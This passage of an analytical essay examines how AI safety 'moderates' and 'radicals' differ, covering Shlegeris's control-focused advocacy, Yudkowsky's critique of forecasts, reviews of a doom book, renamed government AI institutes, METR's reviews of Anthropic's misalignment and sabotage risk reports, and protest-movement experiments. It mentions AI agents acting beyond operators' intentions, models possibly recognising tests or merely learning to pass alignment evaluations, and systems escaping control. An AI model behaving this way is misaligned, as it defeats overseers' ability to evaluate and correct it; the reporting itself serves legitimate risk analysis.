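Shlegeris doesn't consider any of this a strong reason to believe moderates have the right strategy, and he warns that working at an AI company poses substantial risks to one's judgement. He wrote the post in about 20 minutes and later regretted not spending longer on it. His evidence is his own experience, but the mechanism is plausible because experts catch mistakes that a lay audience would miss.

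Several commenters on the post replied that experts can also pass on their mistakes. Company staff will correct a moderate whenever he disagrees with them, even when they are wrong, and he may come to accept constraints that only they regard as fixed. Friendship adds to the problem, because it is hard to believe that people you like are doing something terrible. One defender of Shlegeris answered that moderates mostly deal with the companies' safety researchers, who aren't generally doing bad things.

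Another commenter compared the argument to telling someone to look for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. A physicist would get more of almost every benefit Shlegeris lists, but that is no reason for people worried about AI to take up physics. What a company could do cheaply is an easier question than how governments could prevent extinction, and thinking clearly about the first may not help much with the second.

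Experts may also demand a standard of proof that nobody can meet, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. Someone who argues that it could cause extinction will therefore get some detail wrong or leave it unsupported. A specialist who spots the flaw may conclude that the speaker doesn't know the subject, and return to narrower questions that experiments can answer. A moderate who depends on such specialists has a reason to avoid discussing extinction.

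Access to companies also makes moderates less candid in public. Shlegeris shares most of his sharper opinions privately, with the people who need to hear them. He agreed with commenters that moderates are less free to criticise companies publicly, and thought this harmed the wider group's understanding more than his own. Outsiders hear what moderates ask for but not how alarmed they are, and may assume they aren't alarmed.

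A commenter asked Shlegeris whether his persuasion had worked, and he pointed to AI companies' research on control, including Google DeepMind's safety plan. A sceptic thought control was such an obvious idea that the companies would have pursued it anyway. Shlegeris believes that he and his colleagues made a big difference, but nobody can observe what the companies would have done without them.

### Yudkowsky's reply

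Eliezer Yudkowsky replied under Shlegeris's post that people become moderates by believing things that sound moderate. As he describes it, the researchers and funders who socialised together were comfortable with anyone who expected human-level AI in 2050 and put the risk at 5%. People who followed the evidence to other conclusions stopped fitting in, and the others called them extremists. He argues that the group kept agreeable beliefs regardless of whether they were true.

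Both figures come from work at Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety research. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She compared the task with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her median date was 2050, and she gave roughly a 25% chance that it would happen before 2040. Yudkowsky published a long attack on the method in 2021, so he was not relying purely on hindsight. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, and progress since then makes 2050 look much too late.

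The 5% came from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened:

- People can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at tasks that bring power: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
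- Making them safe is much harder than making ones that merely look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some of them seek power in ways that do enormous damage: 65%.
- This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans: 40%.
- That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying them gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people hesitate to give any single step a probability close to 100%, so multiplying enough steps produces a small number whatever the subject. They also forget routes to the same outcome that skip a step. Multiplication doesn't always give a low answer, since assigning 90% to all six steps would give 53%. But a commenter who defended Carlsmith on other points agreed that the report commits the fallacy, because AI could take over even without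 the strong incentives in the second step.

Yudkowsky wrongly described the 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, when it was the chance that there would be strong incentives to build a narrowly defined kind of system. He accepted the correction. The step he picked also has little effect on the result, which is lowered most by the two 40% steps. Replacing 80% with 100% raises the final estimate only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

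Two poor forecasts can't establish that moderates select for agreeable beliefs, particularly when Yudkowsky chose them because he thought they were poor. A fair test would compare predictions that moderates and radicals made in advance. One commenter cited a radical prediction that could be included, Yudkowsky's older expectation that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Still, if social comfort did shape moderates' estimates, those estimates should err towards reassurance more often than towards alarm. Cotra later brought her date forward, and Carlsmith raised his 5% estimate to above 10%. Both revisions fit Yudkowsky's theory, but honest forecasters could also have made them in response to unexpectedly fast progress.

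His reply also misses much of Shlegeris's argument. Shlegeris was recommending a moderate strategy, which, as another commenter pointed out, is different from holding moderate beliefs. He also noted that hardly anyone was pressing companies for specific safety practices in 2020. Both men could be right, since having to persuade experts could improve someone's reasoning about monitoring systems while wanting to stay welcome among those experts could lower his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

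In the same comment, Yudkowsky also distanced himself from Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is the highest on most lists. He mocked Yampolskiy as someone who loves being an extremist and imagines he has proved that nobody can align AI. A commenter asked how Yudkowsky knew that Yampolskiy wasn't simply stating an honest belief. Moderates could ask the same about Yudkowsky's account of them, since he also infers their motives from their conclusions.

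Other commenters objected to the words "moderate" and "radical". One said he couldn't think of a time when he would be happy to be called a radical. Another argued that the word assumes the danger is exaggerated, because few people would call it radical to stop AI if everyone agreed it was about to kill them. They suggested alternatives such as "marginalists" and "revolutionaries". The objection doesn't affect Shlegeris's point about expert audiences, but it shows that people can do boundary work with a label without intending to insult anyone. A legislator who hears one group called moderate and the other radical gets a cue about whom to trust before hearing either argument.

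### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and researchers who shared some of their worry had to decide publicly how much of the book to accept. Its thesis is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. It gives no date. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international ban under which governments would monitor even small clusters of advanced chips and enforce the ban with military strikes on data centres if necessary.

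In his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris thought the book's first two parts were the best available explanation of the danger for general readers and the last part, on what to do, was pretty bad. He recommended the book to lay readers but didn't accept its thesis, because he thought Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to address crucial counterarguments.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, was disappointed by Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He objected to its comparison between training an AI and evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who had more children, yet humans invented contraception, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to become similarly indifferent to what their developers trained them for. MacAskill thought this analogy was weak because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect and test what they are making and change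 course. He also thought the book assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities and treated any misalignment (a difference between an AI's goals and the ones its developers intended) as catastrophic. He had a low opinion of the book's proposed ban as well.

Clara Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk, made a related criticism in *More Was Possible*. She thought Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion still depended on their long-standing claim that AI would improve itself explosively fast, although their book no longer argued for it properly. She also disliked the writing and found the case less coherent than in their earlier work.

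Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to MacAskill, and his colleague Max Harms replied to Collier. Both said the argument doesn't require a sudden jump, because however gradually AI improves, there will be a first time when a system could overpower humanity if it tried. Developers can learn from a weaker system that tries to escape and fails, but they get no second attempt if a stronger one succeeds.

The reviewers' lower estimates therefore depend heavily on how much people can learn from weaker systems before that point. If the lessons carry over, the success of safeguards on this year's models is good evidence that they will work on next year's. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the lessons carry over, partly because a system that can't win against humans has a reason to behave well that a more powerful one lacks. The speed of takeoff still matters because slower progress would leave more time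 to learn, but more time doesn't guarantee that the lessons will apply to more powerful systems.

The same premise explains much of the disagreement about remedies. Someone who expects the lessons to carry over will value Shlegeris's easy-to-implement measures and worry that an early ban would waste time researchers could spend studying increasingly capable systems, while someone who doesn't will see those measures as close to useless. Collier's complaints about the prose are relevant to whether the book will persuade readers, but not to whether AI will kill people.

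All three reviewers disagreed openly with the radicals, but they named the people and claims they were criticising, so Bensinger and Harms could answer them point by point. Amodei's January 2026 essay instead attacked unnamed "doomers". Shlegeris's review also shows that a moderate can reject a radical's estimate and remedy and still tell people to read him. Opponents of safeguards can quote any of these reviews selectively, but they will find less to use in Shlegeris's.

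### Two institutes change their names

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the British and American governments had declined to sign a declaration on AI that dozens of other countries supported.

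Kyle's department announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse, which it would run jointly with the Home Office. But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

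The new name changed the institute's public emphasis more than its treatment of catastrophic risk. "Security" usually implies an attacker, such as a terrorist or a hostile state. The word fits less well when the danger comes from the AI system itself, as when people lose control of a model that nobody has hacked or misused. The institute kept researching that danger, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

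The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The new centre would still test models under voluntary agreements with companies, but concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome for American companies.

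The word "demonstrable" matters most for catastrophe estimates because it favours risks that officials can already measure. A laboratory can demonstrate that a model helps a novice plan a cyber-attack, but not that a model more powerful than any in existence would escape human control. The wording is convenient for testing but leaves out much of what worries both moderates and radicals. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US institute, issued his own warning in September 2026.

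Wired reported in March 2025 that the institute's parent agency had already removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of outside research partners, and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias". President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI that January. Political instruction explains most of the American change in vocabulary. There is little reason to think the institute's scientists had re-examined the risk and found it smaller.

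Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, so its staff are civil servants and it doesn't regulate anyone. They do research and advise, and if they publicly demanded a ban on superintelligence, they would be contradicting their own ministers. They also depend on AI companies for early access to models. Like Shlegeris, they hold back partly because they need the people who have the information to keep talking to them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

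Statements by British ministers and officials in the autumn of 2026 help separate their wording from their assessment. On 7 September Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament about several AI agents that had acted in ways their operators didn't intend, including one at the institute. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he put the benefits first, as Amodei often does. He began with economic growth, science and public services and said Britain should seize the opportunity, then turned to the incidents and the need for human control to keep pace with AI's capabilities.

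Later that month, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill from the MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. After a wave of extinction warnings, Narayan instead called on countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Defences are a less obvious answer to a system that escapes its own developers than to attackers, though stronger security would presumably help with such a system too.

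The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, then described companies using AI to build their next models in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. They believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems.

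Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The MP Liam Byrne, who had asked him about loss of control, published the exchange as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham called the moment hugely significant and said that humans must remain in control. He proposed four principles: control of AI at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and getting the most benefit while limiting harm. He said he didn't want "to create a sense that all is doom", and pointed to AI's promise for health research and productivity.

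Burnham's disclaimer is an example of distancing, while the directors' letter is a warning that gives no estimate of the chance of catastrophe. An institute with "security" in its name had told the prime minister that people might lose control of AI, so the renaming evidently hadn't stopped it from raising the subject. But Burnham's office published the letter, and a prime minister who disliked its conclusion might not have. When such an institute makes a mild statement, outsiders can't easily tell whether the mildness reflects the views of its experts or those of ministers.

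### Probability in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has to the reports of the UN's climate panel. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate advisers. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence and does not recommend policies.

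Neither edition of the International AI Safety Report gives a probability of catastrophe. In the first edition, Bengio and his colleagues reported that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe. They also reported broad agreement that AI systems at the time weren't capable of it. The second edition describes the disagreement without trying to settle it.

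Bengio could leave out his own 20% estimate without abandoning it, because his job as chair was to represent experts and governments who disagree. The climate panel does attach numbers to words, defining "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, but it can draw on long temperature records and well-tested physics. AI researchers' answers about extinction change with the wording of the question, so an average of them would look more precise than it was.

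The drawback of this caution is that "experts disagree" is equally true whether most of them think the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 3. Ministers can cite the experts who find loss of control implausible to justify doing nothing, or cite the others to justify strict rules. Bengio and his colleagues do address the problem of acting without agreement, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Early rules may turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. This is more even-handed than Amodei's demand for evidence of imminent danger before governments go much further, because it also considers the risk of waiting.

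### "Low risk", for now

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has to give more definite judgments than Bengio's panel does, because companies ask it whether particular models are dangerous. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* covering its models up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted.

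A developer can argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe because it is incapable of doing so, has no inclination to, or would be stopped by safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses all three arguments, with different degrees of confidence. Anthropic considered it unlikely that its models had strong covert capabilities, and "very unlikely" that they had severe misalignment that affected all their behaviour and had gone unnoticed. If they were misaligned in this way, however, Anthropic thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. It acknowledged that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

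In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

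A finding of low risk that depends on a model's limited capability applies only until somebody builds a more capable one. If a model is safe because its developers have aligned it, or because monitoring reliably catches bad behaviour, there is at least some reason to hope its successor will be safe too. Yudkowsky could accept all of METR's conclusion about July's models without lowering his estimate of the risk from superintelligence.

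METR had relied partly on the same reasoning a year before. In October 2025, its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and cited the models' limited capability as part of the case for low risk. Models have improved greatly since, so METR can't rely on limited capability indefinitely.

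For their October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers said Anthropic's feedback led to minor wording changes and improvements to their method but did not change their conclusions. Their published criticism was severe, so there is little sign that the veto softened their judgement.

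A second METR review, on 5 November, covered AI that speeds up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time METR had much greater access to the company's data. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which may be a good reason, but readers still have to take much of METR's finding on trust.

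Cotra (2026) had warned about this kind of dependence on private judgement in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can check, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to take control. Training may only have taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. Cotra, whose 2050 forecast Yudkowsky cites as typical moderate complacency, now thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

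## What experiments on protest movements show about distancing

People who distance themselves from doomers expect an audience to think better of them for it, and psychologists can test that kind of expectation. They invent a moderate group and a radical one, tell some people that the moderates have condemned the radicals, tell others something different, and ask everyone how much they support the moderates. They assign the versions at random, so a large enough difference in support must come from the text. Haines could not separate causes this way with his figures on civil rights funding. Most of these experiments concern climate and animal rights campaigners.

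### Condemning the radicals or endorsing them

The most direct test is *They're going too far*, an Austrian study of 1,407 adults who weren't activists. The psychologists who ran it set quotas for age, gender and region, but recruited only 96 of the 176 women over 65 they wanted. They preregistered the study, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance.

Participants read about two invented climate groups. KlimaAlarm was always moderate, while KlimaJetzt used either moderate or radical tactics. KlimaAlarm then either endorsed what KlimaJetzt had done or distanced itself from it. Average support for KlimaAlarm in the four versions was as follows:

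| | KlimaJetzt is moderate | KlimaJetzt is radical |
|---|---|---|
| KlimaAlarm endorses it | 3.84 | 3.96 |
| KlimaAlarm distances itself | 3.72 | 4.60 |

Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Psychologists usually divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation to get an effect size called Cohen's *d*, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. When KlimaAlarm distanced itself from its neighbour, its support was 0.88 points higher if the neighbour was radical rather than moderate, a *d* of 0.48. When it endorsed its neighbour, its support was 0.12 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. With a radical neighbour, KlimaAlarm got 0.64 points more support by distancing itself than by endorsing the neighbour, or about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' willingness to act on KlimaAlarm's behalf followed the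 same pattern.

The table also gives evidence against the view that any association with radicals is harmful. Endorsing radicals meant that KlimaAlarm missed out on a gain, but it did no worse than when it endorsed fellow moderates. Participants even expected other people to support KlimaAlarm more when the group alongside it was radical, whether or not KlimaAlarm endorsed that group.

KlimaAlarm also got no more support when it distanced itself from a moderate neighbour than when it endorsed that neighbour, and participants rated it as less warm (4.05 against 4.43). So criticising an ally helped only when the ally had done something most people disliked.

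The researchers explain that distancing itself from radicals makes a group seem less radical, so people identify with it more, meaning they feel that its members are like them. This in turn makes them more willing to support it. The researchers' statistical model was consistent with this explanation. After adjustment for age, gender, education and politics, the presence of a radical group raised identification with KlimaAlarm by 1.04 points when KlimaAlarm distanced itself from the radicals, but by only about 0.28 when it endorsed them.

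However, the researchers randomly assigned only the first step in this chain. They measured the rest by asking people questions, and people who already like KlimaAlarm may call it reasonable and similar to themselves for that reason. The experiment is good evidence that distancing raised support relative to endorsement, but weaker evidence of why it did.

It also leaves out the option most moderates have most of the time, saying nothing about the radicals. All 1,407 participants read one of the four versions above, and KlimaAlarm took a position in each. The Austrian data therefore can't show how much distancing helped KlimaAlarm and how much endorsement hurt it. If a silent KlimaAlarm would have scored 4.60 beside the radicals, the same as when it distanced itself, then the whole difference came from the harm of endorsement. If it would have scored 3.96, the same as when it endorsed them,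 then the whole difference came from the benefit of distancing.

The study is still a preprint, and no journal version seems to have appeared.

### Moderates who say nothing

The Austrian team adapted its materials from an American study in which the moderates did stay silent. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about one group, whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied independently, and then about a moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone.

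The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants, recruited to include equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either marched and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused meat lorries with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment, on the climate, had 1,656 participants. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its activists either marched peacefully or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

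In both experiments, the moderates gained support when another group used radical tactics, though they did nothing different themselves. Support for the animal rights moderates averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it didn't. For the climate moderates, the averages were 73.15 and 69.31 out of 100. Both gains are small, with a *d* of about 0.14.

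Simpson and colleagues attribute the result to a contrast effect, in which a position looks milder beside a more extreme one. In the climate experiment, participants rated the moderates' tactics at 14.94 out of 100 for radicalness after reading about stone-throwers, and at 19.14 after reading about peaceful marchers. They also identified with the moderates more after reading about the stone-throwers. The opposite process is assimilation, or guilt by association, in which dislike of the radicals spreads to everyone on their side. There was a trace of this too, since the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative once the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs about how popular the moderates were, but the contrast effect was stronger in these experiments.

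Radical tactics produced the gain in support for the moderates, but a radical agenda had no detectable effect on that support in either experiment. In the first experiment, a radical agenda did make people identify with the moderates somewhat more. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats actions as better evidence than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good.

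Participants may also have seen less difference between the two agendas than between the two sets of tactics. In the climate experiment, switching to radical tactics raised ratings of how radical the first group's tactics were by about 46 points, while switching to a radical agenda raised ratings of how radical its agenda was by only 26. If support for the moderates rose in proportion to these ratings, the radical agenda should have added about 2 points. It added about half a point, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. So the experiment is good evidence that tactics matter, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect of agenda.

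Real radicals often combine extreme tactics with extreme demands, and that combination seems to help moderates less than extreme tactics with mild demands. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the radicals' demands were mild, and by 0.05 when their demands were radical too. In the climate experiment, the gains were about 5 points and 2.6. Both differences were in the same direction, but neither was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence.

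Simpson and colleagues also warned that their design made the two groups easy to contrast, because participants read about them in quick succession, each with its own name and a clear description. Somebody who hears about a blockade and, a few months later, a peaceful march may remember only "climate protesters". Opponents of a movement can also try to convince people that the moderates and the radicals are the same group. However, the researchers thought that moderates who openly dissociated themselves from the radicals might gain more than the silent moderates in their study had. The Austrian result fits that guess but can't confirm it, because the Austrian study had no group of silent moderates for comparison.

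### How large the gain is

Other researchers have since tried to measure what radicals do for silent moderates, with results that range from a substantial gain to none. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, gave participants invented newspaper articles about two protest groups. Their first experiment, with 485 people in Britain, concerned a university that had cut back on environmentally friendly catering. A group called PlanetVeg held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. A second group, SuperGreens, either did much the same or harassed people who showed no interest in its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. (In a third version both groups were violent.)

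Support for PlanetVeg was 4.12 out of 7 when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful. The difference has an effect size (*d*) of 0.50, more than three times what Simpson and colleagues had found.

The second experiment, with 455 Americans, gave a much weaker result. Its articles described campaigners against fracking in Uintah County who had split into two groups over tactics. The violent activists rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Support for the peaceful group was slightly higher when it appeared alongside them (*d* = 0.16), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gain was clear among participants who strongly sympathised with environmentalism and absent among the least sympathetic. Dasch and colleagues had predicted this pattern, but the difference between those two sets of participants also fell short of significance.

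*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, December 2025) reported an attempt to repeat the British experiment, using only the two versions needed to measure the moderates' gain. Kane found almost no effect on support (*d* = 0.03) or identification (*d* = −0.04). His sample was small (127 people) and American, with far fewer conservatives than the British one (27% against 48%). With so few people, the margin of error is about 0.35 either way, so the result casts doubt on an effect of 0.50 among Americans, but Kane could easily have missed one of 0.14.

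The table compares the results. The last column shows how much support for the moderates changed, in standard deviations, when the other group was radical instead of moderate. The figures for Simpson and colleagues are calculated from their averages.

| Experiment | Country | Moderates' position on the other group | Change in support (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *They’re going too far* | Austria | distanced themselves | 0.48 |
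| *They’re going too far* | Austria | endorsed it | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | US | silent | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | US | silent | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | UK | silent | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | US | silent, after a split over tactics | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Kane, catering | US | silent | 0.03 (not significant) |

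None of the experiments compares distancing with silence directly, so they cannot settle whether distancing helps moderates more. The Austrian gain of 0.48 with distancing is more than three times the American gain of 0.14 with silence, but the British moderates gained 0.50 without criticizing the radicals. The British result looks like an outlier, since all the American estimates are small. The experiments also differ in country, cause, wording and how nasty the radicals were, and any of these differences could matter more than what the moderates said.

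The British experiment also casts doubt on the first link in the causal chain. Participants rated PlanetVeg as slightly more extreme when SuperGreens was violent than when it was peaceful (2.32 against 2.08), yet they supported PlanetVeg more. In the fracking experiment, the moderates' extremity rating hardly changed. So moderates can gain support without seeming less radical. The later link, from identification to support, has held up better, since British participants identified more with PlanetVeg when SuperGreens was violent.

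### What happens to the radicals and their cause

Radicals who help moderates usually lose support themselves. In a 2020 paper, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff described an "activist's dilemma" in which the actions that win a movement attention also reduce support for it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, and found that extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. An earlier version of the work, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, reported three experiments, including one on Black Lives Matter. It defined extreme tactics broadly, to include inflammatory rhetoric as well as blocking roads and damaging property.

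Every experiment in the table that compared a radical group with a peaceful one supports this. In Austria, support for KlimaJetzt fell from 3.38 to 2.13 when its tactics were radical. In the American animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, and a radical agenda lowered it from 4.46 to 2.53. The radical agenda reduced support for the group about twice as much as the radical tactics did, and it hardly helped the moderates.

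Comparison with moderates can further reduce support for a radical group. In the fracking experiment, Dasch and colleagues found that the violent group had less support when the other group was peaceful than when both were violent (*d* = 0.54), even though the violent group was described in identical words. The British experiment showed no significant loss of this kind.

It is much less clear whether the damage spreads beyond the radicals to their cause. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics made no difference to participants' answers about meat-eating, environmental behaviour and climate policy. Nylund and colleagues compared a peaceful rally with a blockade and spray paint in two studies, with 178 and 511 participants. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reported that people thought the disruptive activists more immoral and supported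 their group less, but the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider movement.

A preprint by Fuller and colleagues, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, conflicts with these findings on both counts. In its experiments, extreme tactics reduced support for climate policies as well as for the protesters, and a moderate group gained nothing from the comparison. If these results are right, moderates would have more reason to worry about radicals than the American and British results suggest, but condemning the radicals wouldn't necessarily repair the damage. Someone who has turned against a climate policy because of a blockade may think better of the moderates who condemned the blockade without changing her mind about the policy.

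### Real groups and real newspapers

Participants in an experiment already have opinions about real groups such as Greenpeace, but not about invented ones, so Markus Ostarek and colleagues, including Simpson, studied a real protest. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after. Over about two weeks, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, and to support it more.

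This is evidence that the positive effect isn't confined to invented groups and that it can follow disruption without violence. But people weren't randomly assigned to become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Those who started paying attention to climate news that month may have warmed to Friends of the Earth for other reasons, especially as the annual UN climate summit was under way. The survey also looks at how radicals affect support for moderates in general, so it can't show whether a moderate group gains from distancing itself or simply from being the milder option.

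*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from German newspapers between 2018 and 2023. The texts covered Fridays for Future, which mostly holds authorised marches, and Last Generation, which blocked roads and vandalised buildings and artworks. A language model rated how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against human ratings.

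The effect depended on the readership. For every ten extra articles about the radical group Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about the moderate group Fridays for Future rose by 7% at the left-leaning *Zeit* and fell by 5% at the right-leaning *Welt*. News articles also seemed more favourable to Fridays for Future after coverage of Last Generation than after coverage of Fridays for Future itself. This was mainly because journalists became less favourable to Fridays for Future when they had recently written about it a lot, so the difference seems to reflect fatigue more than admiration.

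These results conflict with those of Simpson and colleagues, who found that party made no difference to the gain. One reason may be that people who comment on newspaper websites are unusually engaged and partisan. Another may be that *Welt* readers already disliked Fridays for Future, whereas participants in the American experiment had no existing dislike of Global Warming Warning, which was an invented group.

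Mayrhofer and colleagues also found no lasting gain for the moderates, and something closer to a loss among *Zeit* commenters. Over the long run, every 100 articles about Fridays for Future were associated with a 14% rise in the odds of a more favourable comment, compared with only a 7% rise for every 100 articles about Last Generation. The study was observational, and many other things changed in Germany over those five years. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a rating given minutes after reading a paragraph reflects a lasting change of opinion.

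A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen covers the wider research on radical flanks. According to a summary in *Study of the month*, on the University of Hamburg blog Climate Matters, radicals can strengthen or weaken moderates and rarely have no effect. Many studies find that radicals make moderate demands seem more reasonable, while the negative effects tend to appear when violence is involved.

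That last finding is hard to reconcile with the experiments, where moderates gained from stone-throwing and an injured security guard. A plausible explanation is that participants in an experiment always know which group threw the stones, whereas after a real riot many people don't, and a moderate organisation may have to tell them. If so, distancing would be most valuable where the public can't already tell the groups apart. Findings of "no difference" may be rare because journals have long preferred positive or negative findings to null ones. Kane posted his null result online, where a reviewer of the published literature might never see it.

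### What the participants were rating

The most consistent finding across these studies is that people support radicals less than they support moderates, and also identify with radicals less. Moderates often gain, but usually only a little, and in Germany the gain depended on the audience's politics. Only the Austrian experiment varied whether moderates distanced themselves, and it found that they do better to condemn unpopular tactics than to endorse them. KlimaAlarm objected to another group's actions, and none of these experiments tested moderates who object to what radicals believe or to how likely they think a disaster is.

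Nearly all the experimental results also rest on what people said after reading about a group. Dasch and colleagues asked participants whether they would join a protest, donate or share a post. In their second experiment, Simpson and colleagues asked whether people would attend an event or sign a petition. Agreeing to such things in an online survey takes almost no effort, and many people who say they would go to a demonstration don't go.

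*Do Words Matter* (2026) came closer to measuring behaviour. In its main experiment, 1,907 participants read about climate activists and then decided whether to give part of their own earnings to a climate charity. Those who read negative coverage gave slightly less than those who read neutral coverage, but the result was inconclusive, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.052). Under neutral coverage, an exploratory analysis linked radical tactics to lower donations, because people found those tactics less acceptable and less effective.

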